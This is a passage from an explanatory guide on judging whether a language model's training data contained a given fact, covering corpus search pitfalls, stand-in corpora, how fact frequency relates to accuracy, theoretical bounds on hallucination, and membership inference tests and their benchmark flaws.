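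| The same sentence, copied on another site | Yes | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| The Boardwalk hosted the debut of Oasis. | Yes | – | Hit | Hit |
| El primer concierto de Oasis fue en el Boardwalk. | Yes | – | Hit | – |
| The Gallagher brothers' band made its debut at the Boardwalk. | Yes | – | – | – |
| Oasis rehearsed at the Boardwalk. | No | – | Hit | – |
| The Oasis Motel is close to the Boardwalk. | No | – | Hit | – |
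| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **6** | **3** |

None of the queries gives the right count. Searching for the exact sentence misses most of the wordings. Searching for both names finds more of them but also picks up the rehearsal and the motel. Adding words for a first performance removes those two and the Spanish page. The evaluator has to think of searching for "Gallagher" to find the page about the Gallagher brothers' band. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), a study of how models learn to compare countries and other entities, handles this by adding up the counts for every name an entity goes by, such as "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S."

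Real counts can vary far more than these. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages with about 1.4 trillion tokens. The phrase "olympics gold medalist" appeared 838 times, "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, and the British spelling, "olympic gold medallist", 22,506 times. Somebody who searched only for the first version would have found less than 1% of the total.

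The search engines also limit what a query can find. infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so a search for "boardwalk" won't find "Boardwalk". infini-gram matches whole tokens, and when a query joins two terms with AND, it counts them only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, a window the user can widen to at most 1,000. It may therefore miss a page that names Oasis in its title and the Boardwalk far below. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often possible diagnoses appear near related concepts, had to split up its queries because the engine accepts at most four alternatives joined by OR.

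Common words can also produce a false zero. If a term in an AND query has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random sample of 50,000 documents. Suppose a million documents contain "Oasis" and 20 of them also mention the Boardwalk. The sample covers one document in twenty, so the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising the sample to 500,000, the most the service allows, lowers that chance to about one in a million.

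Another option is soft search, which also accepts words with similar meanings. Yoneda and colleagues represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. Their program drops unpromising combinations during the search, so nearly all searches of FineWeb-Edu finish in under 0.3 seconds. Of 2,564 benchmark questions, exact matching flagged 338 as present in the corpus, and soft search flagged 36 more. Inspection confirmed 29 of those 36. But similar wording can state a different fact. For "olympics gold medalist", the program rated "olympics silver medalist" a closer match than "olympic gold medallist". It also compares one word at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

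Exact matching misses almost all thoroughly reworded text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data, using all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the text from earlier stages. They found a counterpart for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. They then ran the filters developers use to remove test questions from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the pairs. The problem is smaller for the Oasis fact because most ways of stating it keep both names, whereas a programming task can stay the same even if every word changes. The filters' low catch rate is still a good reason to search for names instead of sentences and then read the results.

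### NanoKnow: sorting questions by what the corpus contains

Reading every hit isn't practical for thousands of questions. In NanoKnow, Gu and colleagues automated the job for the nanochat models, which trained mainly on a subset of FineWeb-Edu with 97 million documents. They used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 10,570 from SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages. The procedure has three steps:

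1. A BM25 keyword search retrieves the 100 documents that best match the question.
2. A string match checks whether any of them contains the known answer, ignoring capitals and extra spaces.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the 256 words on either side of the answer and judges whether the passage really answers the question.

The last step removes coincidental matches. For "Love Yourself by Justin Bieber is about who?", the expected answer is Rihanna, and the string match found her name in a sentence about Icelandic musicians and their collaborators. In Natural Questions, 73.9% of items had a string match, and 66.2% remained after this step. For SQuAD, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%. About one in ten questions that passed the string match had therefore passed by coincidence. Gu and colleagues call the questions that remained "supported" and all the others "unsupported".

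An unsupported label can be wrong, since the right document might rank below the top 100 or word the answer differently. In a check of these labels, nanochat d32, a model with 1.9 billion weights, gave the exact answer to 0.8% of the unsupported Natural Questions items and 1.5% of the unsupported SQuAD items.

The same model answered only 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions items and 11.4% of the supported SQuAD ones, so even those low rates could mean that some unsupported questions were really in the corpus. If the model answered such questions at the supported rate, they would make up about 4% of the unsupported Natural Questions items (0.8 ÷ 19.6) and 13% of the SQuAD ones (1.5 ÷ 11.4). The true shares would be lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses. But the facts that a search misses are probably stated on few pages, and a model is less likely to know such facts, which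 would make the shares higher. The labels therefore look good for Natural Questions and somewhat less reliable for SQuAD.

Even the best nanochat models gave the exact answer to only a quarter of the supported Natural Questions items, and more flexible grading by a language model raised that only to 28.3%. Gu and colleagues counted the documents that passed the final check for each question and divided the questions into four groups: 1–5 documents, 6–20, 21–50, and 51 or more. In the larger models, accuracy more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest, in line with wider evidence on frequency. The 561-million-weight models showed no such increase. The search never retrieves more than 100 documents, so a fact on 100 pages and one on 100,000 fall into the same group.

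These models have at most 2.2 billion weights, and their low scores don't apply to leading models, which encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. But anyone with an open corpus can use the same three-step method, and answering the Oasis question would take only a keyword search and a few minutes of reading.

### What a hit in a stand-in corpus shows

With a closed model, the evaluator has to search a substitute for the training data. Common Crawl is the least processed option, while FineWeb and Dolma are open collections already filtered for training. All three will overlap somewhat with the private corpus, because most developers draw on the same public web, but nobody outside the company can measure how much.

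A hit in Common Crawl means that the page was public and that a crawler collected it, but the developer may still have discarded it before training. DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection drawn from Common Crawl, has 17 terabytes of text, against about 1,000 for all of Common Crawl. Some of that difference is duplicate pages, but a lot of it is text that the filters rejected. A hit in a filtered collection is better evidence that the developer trained on the page, since the page has passed one team's filters for text worth training on.

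Filters don't remove text evenly either. According to infini-gram mini, the phrase "University of Washington" appears 893,632 times in the January 2025 crawl and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, so it is about twice as common per terabyte in the filtered set. Filters may well be more likely to remove a fan's list of old Manchester gigs than a page about a university. A collection like FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational content, is an especially poor place to look for such a list.

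Several separate pages make a much stronger case than one. If each page has a probability *s* of surviving the developer's filters, and the pages survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* pages gets through is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If *s* is one in ten, a fact on three pages has a 27% chance of reaching the model, and a fact on thirty pages has a 96% chance. These figures are too high because real pages aren't independent. Thirty copies of one article are likely to pass or fail together, and deduplication (removing repeated text) may leave only one. The model is then still exposed to the fact, but far less often than the hit count suggests. Deduplication can also remove a fact altogether if a developer treats two versions of an article as duplicates and keeps the one without it.

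The evaluator also has to check that the hit is about the fact in question. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 385 false sentences written by an OLMo 2 model. In 123 of them, about a third, the two names in the sentence appeared together in the training corpus, but the model stated the wrong relation between them. Similarly, pages that mention Oasis and the Boardwalk can be about rehearsals.

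QuCo-RAG provides some of the better evidence that a stand-in corpus is useful. The system counts how often the two names in a model's claim appear together in the OLMo 2 corpus, and if they never do, it looks up a source and has the model rewrite the sentence. It also looks up sources at the start if the names in the question are rare. Min and colleagues tested the system with models whose training data are private. With QuCo-RAG, GPT-5-chat's exact-match accuracy on two sets of multi-step questions rose to 59.7% and 48.4%, compared with 51.0% and 42.9% for the best alternative method. They attribute this to large web corpora sharing much of their content.

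That may be right, but the result doesn't test it directly. If two names never appear together in 4 trillion tokens, a claim that connects them is probably false, whatever GPT-5 was trained on. So the counts could be helping because they track what is true rather than what the model saw. QuCo-RAG's lookups are also worded differently from those of competing methods, which could explain part of the gain.

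### What a miss shows

A search of the model's own corpus can miss a fact that is there only if the query was bad. A search of a stand-in corpus can also miss it because the private corpus may contain text that the stand-in lacks, such as the books, licensed collections and synthetic text that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5. A biography of the band could state the fact even if no web page in the stand-in did. Synthetic text can repeat a fact in wording no human author used, and a page in another language may spell the names differently.

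*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) checked 700 sentences from model answers by hand and counted how often the subject and object of each appeared together in a reference corpus, a snapshot of Wikipedia. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Some of the correct sentences with a count of zero were probably guesses, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

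Min and colleagues treat a zero count as a strong warning, which makes sense for their purpose because a false warning only wastes one lookup. An evaluator who treats a zero the same way risks excusing a model for abstaining on a fact that appeared many times in its training data.

The difference between a hit and a miss is easier to see with numbers. A search of a stand-in corpus is a test for exposure, with a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate like any other test. Each result multiplies the odds of exposure:

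odds after = odds before × P(result if exposed) ÷ P(result if not exposed)

Suppose the search gets hits for 60% of the facts in the private corpus and 15% of the facts that aren't in it. These rates are invented, and for a closed model only the developer could measure the real ones. A hit multiplies the odds that a fact is in the private corpus by 4 (60 ÷ 15), and a miss multiplies them by about 0.47 (40 ÷ 85).

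| Probability of exposure before searching | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 99% | 90% |

A hit here is moderate evidence that the model saw the fact, and a miss is weaker evidence that it didn't. The bottom row is close to the Oasis case, where the fact is old and on Wikipedia. After a miss there, the evaluator should suspect a bad query long before doubting that the model saw the fact. The middle row is more like the support act at a minor gig in 1991. A search can change the verdict in that case, but a miss still leaves about one chance in three that the model saw the fact.

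Searching more collections helps less than it seems to, because they overlap. Five filtered versions of Common Crawl will tend to miss the same book. The evaluator gains more from searching under other names, in other languages and in a different type of source.

These indexes can also be older than the model's training data. The newest crawl listed for infini-gram mini is from July 2025, while Claude Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026. If a fact first appeared between those dates, failing to find it in these indexes is no evidence that the training data lacked it.

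## How often a fact must appear before a model can be expected to know it

If a search shows that the Oasis fact appears on three pages of a model's training corpus, we know the model was exposed to it, but not whether three pages are enough for the model to answer the question. Researchers have mostly studied this by taking thousands of facts, counting how often each one appears in an open corpus, and checking how many of them a model trained on that corpus gets right.

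### How accuracy rises with the count

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that name both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

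In a hand-checked sample of 300 of those documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, so a count of ten probably means three or four useful documents.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that named both the subject and the answer (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. It did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few.

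The percentages are out of date. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues' results show that when leading models now get rare facts wrong, it is mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored.

The ranking of facts by frequency is more consistent across corpora. Across five open corpora, the counts for the trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one corpus is usually common in the others. This supports the use of counts from a stand-in corpus. Kandpal and colleagues used one for GPT-3, whose training data are private, and again found that accuracy rose with the count. But they had dropped every question with a count of zero, and most of the rest had between 100 and 100,000 documents. The agreement between corpora may be much weaker for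 rarer facts, such as the name of the support act at a minor gig in 1991.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted an equation to the relationship. They trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that name both the subject and the object of each test fact. The models then ranked a list of possible answers. For a fact with *x* matching sentences, the fitted chance of a correct answer is

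F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

L₀ is the share of errors that no amount of exposure removes, L₀ + x₀ is the error rate at zero matches, and α sets how fast the model learns. The fit gave L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, with α between 0.084 and 0.120. The equation gives these values for the model with the highest α, a Llama-style model with 360 million weights.

| Matching sentences | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
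|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 12% | 19% | 34% | 49% | 62% |

The curve is smooth, so there is no set number of appearances at which a fact becomes known. Christoph and colleagues chose a smooth curve deliberately, because a model can pick up a fact from text about other facts, and it can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later.

The equation underestimates accuracy on common facts. It predicts 71% even at 10,000 matches, but this model got 85.4% right on facts with at least 1,024. The reported accuracies imply that only about 3% of the test facts were that common, so the rarer ones mostly determined the fit.

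### Which count to use

Counting how often a subject appears is easier than counting how often a fact appears, but it is a worse predictor of whether a model knows the fact. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a copy of Wikipedia with labelled mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, the usual measure of popularity. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both, neither the number that mentioned the subject nor the number that mentioned the answer predicted accuracy.

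The two newer studies found different effects of model size. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts but not on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts that appeared in 100 or more passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts. The tests may explain the difference, since picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge than writing one unaided. All of these models had a billion weights or fewer, so we can't infer much about leading models from either result.

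Frequency also leaves a lot unexplained. Between one checkpoint and the next, the largest LMEnt model learned some facts that had appeared in only 1–10 passages and forgot others that had appeared in more than 1,000. Among the most frequent facts, those it answered correctly tended to come from text that named both entities instead of calling them "he" or "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model learns more from some appearances of a fact than from others.

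Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on which name the question uses for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions while varying the subject's name, using alternatives from Wikipedia's redirects. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a footballer's sport wrong when the question used the name José García Castro, but right when it used "Pepillo II". Spelling changes did less harm than aliases and abbreviations.

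In the models with open corpora, accuracy rose both with the frequency of the name in the question and with the total frequency of the entity under all its names. For standard names, the frequency of the name itself added almost nothing once Nishida and colleagues controlled for the total. This is another reason to add up the counts for every name. An evaluator should also ask the question under more than one name before concluding that a model doesn't know the answer.

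### What happens when researchers remove the fact

Changing the training text and retraining the model can separate the effect of frequency from everything else that makes a fact well known, which comparing common facts with rare ones can't fully do. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They found facts the model had just learned at an early checkpoint. In the batch of text before that checkpoint, they replaced every document that named both a fact's subject and its object with an unrelated document, then retrained on the edited batch.

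Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that named either entity, the learning disappeared. So documents that mention both entities help, but so do documents that mention only one.

The size of the remainder should be interpreted cautiously because the edits covered only the latest batch, so the model could still draw on earlier documents that named both entities. The second edit also replaced far more of the batch (17–44%) than the first (at most 5%). Accuracy on other facts barely changed, though, which suggests that the edits didn't damage the model in general.

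Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a whole training stage. They further trained a small model, originally trained on English, on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, using several edited versions of the text. They tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with five possible answers, so random guessing would score 20%.

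| Persian training text | Accuracy on all 500 facts | Accuracy on facts the model got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Everything | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Minus sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Minus every sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Minus a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 30.1% |

The last column isolates what the model learned from Persian by covering only facts it didn't know in English, which it can't have carried over. Accuracy on these facts was 30.1% after removing the sentences that name both subject and object, and 24.4% after removing every sentence that names the subject, about the same as with no Persian training. Oji and colleagues conclude that the model had been connecting names across sentences. The column covers only about 240 facts per model, so the six-point gap could be partly chance, but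 accuracy on all 500 facts fell in the same order.

A same-sentence count also misses these connections. It would record zero co-occurrences of Oasis and the Boardwalk for a page that reads "Oasis formed in Manchester. They played their first gig at the Boardwalk."

### Right answers with a count of zero

A model can answer a question correctly without having seen the fact. The simplest way is through an answer prior, a tendency to give the most common answer for that type of question. A model that always says "English" when asked for a British band's first language will nearly always be right. This is why Nadkarni and colleagues compared a model's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, instead of with zero.

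A model can also infer an answer from related facts, including clues in the name itself. Oji and colleagues tested this by changing the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. For an Iranian person's birthplace, the hard version offered other major Iranian cities, and the easy version used randomly chosen answers to other birthplace questions. After they removed every Persian sentence about the subject, the model scored 32.4% on the hard version and 42.4% on the easy one. The ten-point difference probably comes from associations such as the one between Persian names and Iranian cities.

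Knowledge can also cross between languages. When the subject was missing from the Persian text, the model answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, against 24.4% of those it didn't. The two groups scored nearly the same before any Persian training (27.5% and 24.1%), so easier facts alone don't explain the gap. But most of what the model knew in English did not carry over. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy was close to that of a model with no Persian training, and even for very common subjects it reached only about 50%. This was a hard case, because the model had only 572 million weights and English and Persian use different scripts. Still, a page in another language deserves less weight than one in the language of the question.

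### Facts that appear exactly once

Theory can set limits on what any model could learn from a given corpus. The best-known limit concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues connect a model's errors on these to the singleton rate,

sr = (number of questions whose answer appears exactly once) / N

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a tiny corpus has ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two people with obituaries in a local paper. Two of the ten are singletons, so sr is 0.2. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. If a fifth of what you've read so far came up only once, you probably still have a lot left to see.

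A base model, meaning one that has had only the first stage of training, has to answer questions about those new people too. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a well-calibrated base model must get at least 18% wrong. With a million examples this minimum drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum.

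The singletons are used to estimate how many facts the model never saw, and the unavoidable errors are on those unseen facts. The result therefore doesn't imply that one appearance is too few to learn from. Kalai and colleagues also give a method whose error rate is at most about sr, which is consistent with a model learning every fact from a single appearance.

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer drawn at random, that the answer can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors and varied wording in real text to make matters worse. The most important assumption here is calibration. A base model learns to give answers about as often as its training text does, even for people who don't appear in that text. Post-training can change this, and abstaining is correct when a question is about one of those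 people.

An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and abstentions. It suggests that there is no statistical reason for models to invent article titles, because few real titles are missing from the training text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of this bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. These results explain why some errors are unavoidable, but they are not much use for predicting a particular model's error rate.

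### Errors from limited memory

Would a model that had seen every fact stop making mistakes? Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that it would not, if its memory is limited. They imagine a finite set of random facts, all of them in the training data, and count every other plausible statement as false. The model reads a statement and gives its confidence that the statement belongs to the set. When true facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, the memory needed for each fact is at least

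KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

Here μ_K is the distribution of the model's confidence on true facts, and μ_N is the distribution of its confidence on false statements. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so the bound means that a model needs more memory to distinguish true facts from false statements more sharply.

Guo and Li then work out the best use of a fixed amount of memory under log-loss, the standard training penalty. The best strategy gives every true fact the same high confidence, gives that same confidence to a fraction *q* of false statements, and gives the rest zero. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model is as confident in about one false statement in 1,024 as it is in the true ones. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the model would give this high confidence to roughly one wrong date for every three people.

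No confidence cutoff can separate these false statements from the true ones. A model can accept fewer of them only if it has more memory or also turns down true facts. If it rejects a share ε_K of true facts and accepts a share ε_N of false ones, the minimum becomes

(1 − ε_K) log₂((1 − ε_K)/ε_N) + ε_K log₂(ε_K/(1 − ε_N)) bits per fact

With four bits of memory per fact, a model could accept every true fact but also one in 16 false statements. If it instead rejected half of the true facts, it could accept only about one in 1,000 false statements. A cautious model with little memory to spare will therefore decline some questions whose answers were in its training data, even if its training was perfect.

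Experiments come fairly close to the theory. Guo and Li trained a small network to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and it gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. How well it separated true strings from false ones corresponds to about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. When they further trained a pretrained model on ID numbers or ISBNs, the excess was 14–22%.

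The setting is artificial, because real facts are connected and a chatbot answers questions instead of checking membership in a list. The formula also leaves out how often each fact appears, though frequency presumably affects which facts get a share of the memory. An evaluator can't put a real number into the formula either, because nobody outside the developer, and probably nobody inside, knows how much of a model's memory goes to facts about bands.

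### What a count can support

A count of matching sentences gives an expected success rate over many facts. On Christoph and colleagues' curve, a fact with ten matching sentences has a 34% chance of a correct answer, so the model should get about 340 out of 1,000 such facts right, but the count doesn't show which ones. The facts a model learns can vary even when it trains on the same text in the same order. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated identical stretches of training, they got different results each time, which they attributed to noise from splitting the work across many chips.

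The rate also applies only to a particular model, way of counting and type of question. For a closed model, an evaluator can draw a rough curve of accuracy against frequency by collecting a few hundred facts of the same kind, counting how often each appears in a stand-in corpus, and asking the model about them. If the model gets 80% of a group of 200 right, the margin of error is about six points either way.

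An abstention lowers the odds that a model knows a fact, because models abstain more often on facts they can't answer. Suppose that, when required to answer, a model is right about 90% of the facts that appear a certain number of times in its training data. When allowed to abstain, it declines 5% of the ones it can answer and 60% of the ones it can't. Out of 1,000 such facts, it declines 45 that it could have answered and 60 that it couldn't. So even for facts this common, an "I don't know" is more likely than not to be correct by the recall standard.

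## Membership inference: testing whether a text was trained on

Membership inference checks the model for traces of a text, because searching an open collection can't reveal text that only the developer has. Training on a page makes its words more probable, so if a model predicts a page unusually well, the page may have been in its training corpus. To test a page about the Oasis gig, the evaluator calculates a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the page's tokens, and labels the page a "member" of the corpus if the score is above a cutoff. Papers usually call these tests attacks, because researchers first developed them to study leaks of private data.

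The hard part is deciding what counts as "unusually well", because a model can predict a standard cookie notice on a site it never saw more easily than a dense page it trained on. The scores differ mainly in how they allow for these differences in difficulty.

### The main scores

For a text of T tokens, let ℓₜ be the log probability the model assigns to token t, given the tokens before it. In each formula below, a higher value is evidence that the model was trained on the text.

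| Score | Formula | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (with its sign reversed) | (1/T) · Σ ℓₜ | The model predicts text it trained on better |
| Compression-normalised loss, or "zlib" | Σ ℓₜ ÷ size of the text after zlib compression | Repetitive text is easy to predict, but it also compresses well |
| Min-K% | Mean of the lowest K% of the ℓₜ | Unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words |
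| Min-K%++ | Mean of the lowest K% of (ℓₜ − μₜ)/σₜ | A surprising word means less where the model was unsure what came next |
| Reference ratio | (1/T) · Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜʳᵉᶠ) | A model that never saw the text shows how predictable it is anyway |

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability across all the tokens the model could have produced at that point, and ℓₜʳᵉᶠ comes from a second model, the reference model.

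Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 to the words "first gig at the Boardwalk", with each word counted as one token. The average log probability is −1.20. With K set to 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely fifth of the words, which is "Boardwalk", and gives −2.30. Neither number means much alone, because we don't know what it would have been if the model had never seen the page. Suppose a reference model gives the same probabilities except for "Boardwalk", which gets 0.01. Its average is −1.66, so the reference ratio is 0.46, all of which comes from that one word.

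The ideal reference is the same model trained on the same data without this page, but outsiders almost never have one. All five scores also require the model's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, so they can't be used on the leading closed models.

### Why early results looked better than they were

To measure how well a score works, researchers need texts known to be in the corpus and texts known not to be. When the corpus was private, they often sorted texts by date. The benchmark WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members, which works for any model trained in between. But the two groups are easy to tell apart without a model.

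Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that two methods that don't use the language model outperform the best published attack on WikiMIA. At a false-positive rate of 5%, that attack identified 43.2% of members, while checking whether every date on a page fell before 2023 identified 52.3%. A classifier based only on which words a page contained, trained on four-fifths of the pages and tested on the rest, identified 94.7%.

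Das and colleagues used simple methods like these to beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets they tried, though sometimes barely (on one, the AUCs were 0.799 and 0.796). Even a one-month gap left clues. Physics and computing papers posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command from the paper template of a conference with a March deadline. These results mean that the benchmarks couldn't show whether the published attacks had found anything in the models.

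The same flaw has reappeared in work on closed models. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, describe a test that needs only generated text. For each word in a passage, they give the model everything before it, sample the next word several times, and measure how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. They then repeat the test with unrelated non-member texts placed before the passage, because the added texts disrupt a model's predictions more for passages it trained on. The best AUCs were 0.90 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

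The members in that test were Wikipedia passages about events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members were about events from March to September 2025. A model will find the newer passages harder to predict whether or not it trained on the older ones. Yi and Li compare their method with ten other attacks, but all ten query a model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result comes from dates. Some non-members may also be mislabeled, since Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025. On web pages from the Pile, where members and non-members come from the same collection, the method's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.57, although it was much higher for code and mathematics. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the results for closed models until somebody repeats the test with matched dates.

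When the training corpus is open, researchers can match members and non-members properly. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2 in *OLMo-Detect*, matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and text quality. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. After this matching, a classifier given only the words scored an AUC of 0.50. The best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68 across four model sizes, and zlib, one of the simplest, did as well as any.

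Even 0.68 is too optimistic for an ordinary web page. Zlib averaged 0.59 on text from the first stage of training, where a page about Oasis would normally be. It averaged 0.78 on text from mid-training, a shorter, later stage that uses more selective data, but Shi and colleagues trace that higher score to carefully edited maths problems, which are unusually easy to detect. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion weights, but the scores levelled off at 32 billion. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a mismatch can affect the AUC far more than membership does.

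### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

An AUC near 0.5 could mean that training on a page leaves no trace, or that it leaves one the scores miss. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, distinguished between these explanations with a randomised experiment inside a real training run.

Banaei and colleagues used the OLMo 2 model with one billion weights. The Allen Institute had trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a mid-training stage, and had published the data and its order. The researchers repeated the mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. The institute's released model was therefore nearly identical to theirs but had never trained on those documents.

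The 7,814 pairs of documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Both documents in a pair came from the same type of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the stage began. One document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, went into training.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. To check that they were new, Banaei and colleagues searched about nine terabytes of training data and removed documents that shared a run of 40 or more words with it. Shorter overlaps and paraphrases may remain.

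Training left a trace. Relative to the twin, the model's average log probability per token rose by 0.0221 more for the inserted document than for its partner, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But the difference varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, and documents the model never saw often gained as much as documents it had seen. The trace is therefore very hard to recognise in a single document, even though it is obvious across thousands.

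| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None, Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| None, Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| None, loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| None, zlib | 0.517 | 1.2% |

Guessing would catch 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and none of the scores without a reference did much better. Their AUCs all stayed within 0.07 of chance. Banaei and colleagues conclude that these scores mainly measure how hard a text is to predict. Matching the pairs on difficulty removed most of the differences these scores could detect. This could also explain why zlib did better in OLMo-Detect, which didn't match on difficulty.

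In the second row, a separately trained reference did almost as well as the twin, which is encouraging for anyone with a published training recipe. But that reference benefited from the exact training data, which an evaluator of a closed model lacks.

Some types of document are easier to identify than others. With a separate cutoff for each type, the ratio to the twin caught 52.0% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average traces were about the same size, but the scores of the short, often formulaic posts varied less. With a single cutoff for all documents, dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its noise raised the overall share caught from 3.8% to 8.8%.

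A single sentence provides little evidence for a membership inference test. When Banaei and colleagues tested long arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 when they scored only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096. A sentence stating where Oasis played their first gig is about 16 tokens long, so an evaluator would do better to test the whole page around it.

### Similar documents and whole collections

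The arXiv papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, by an average of 0.0421 per token relative to the twin. That is more than the extra 0.0232 from training on a particular paper. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the model seems to have improved at predicting arXiv papers in general.

An evaluator can mistake a model's familiarity with a type of writing for training on a particular text. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts that it had also never seen. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A page about Oasis could likewise look like training data because the model trained on many other pages about British bands.

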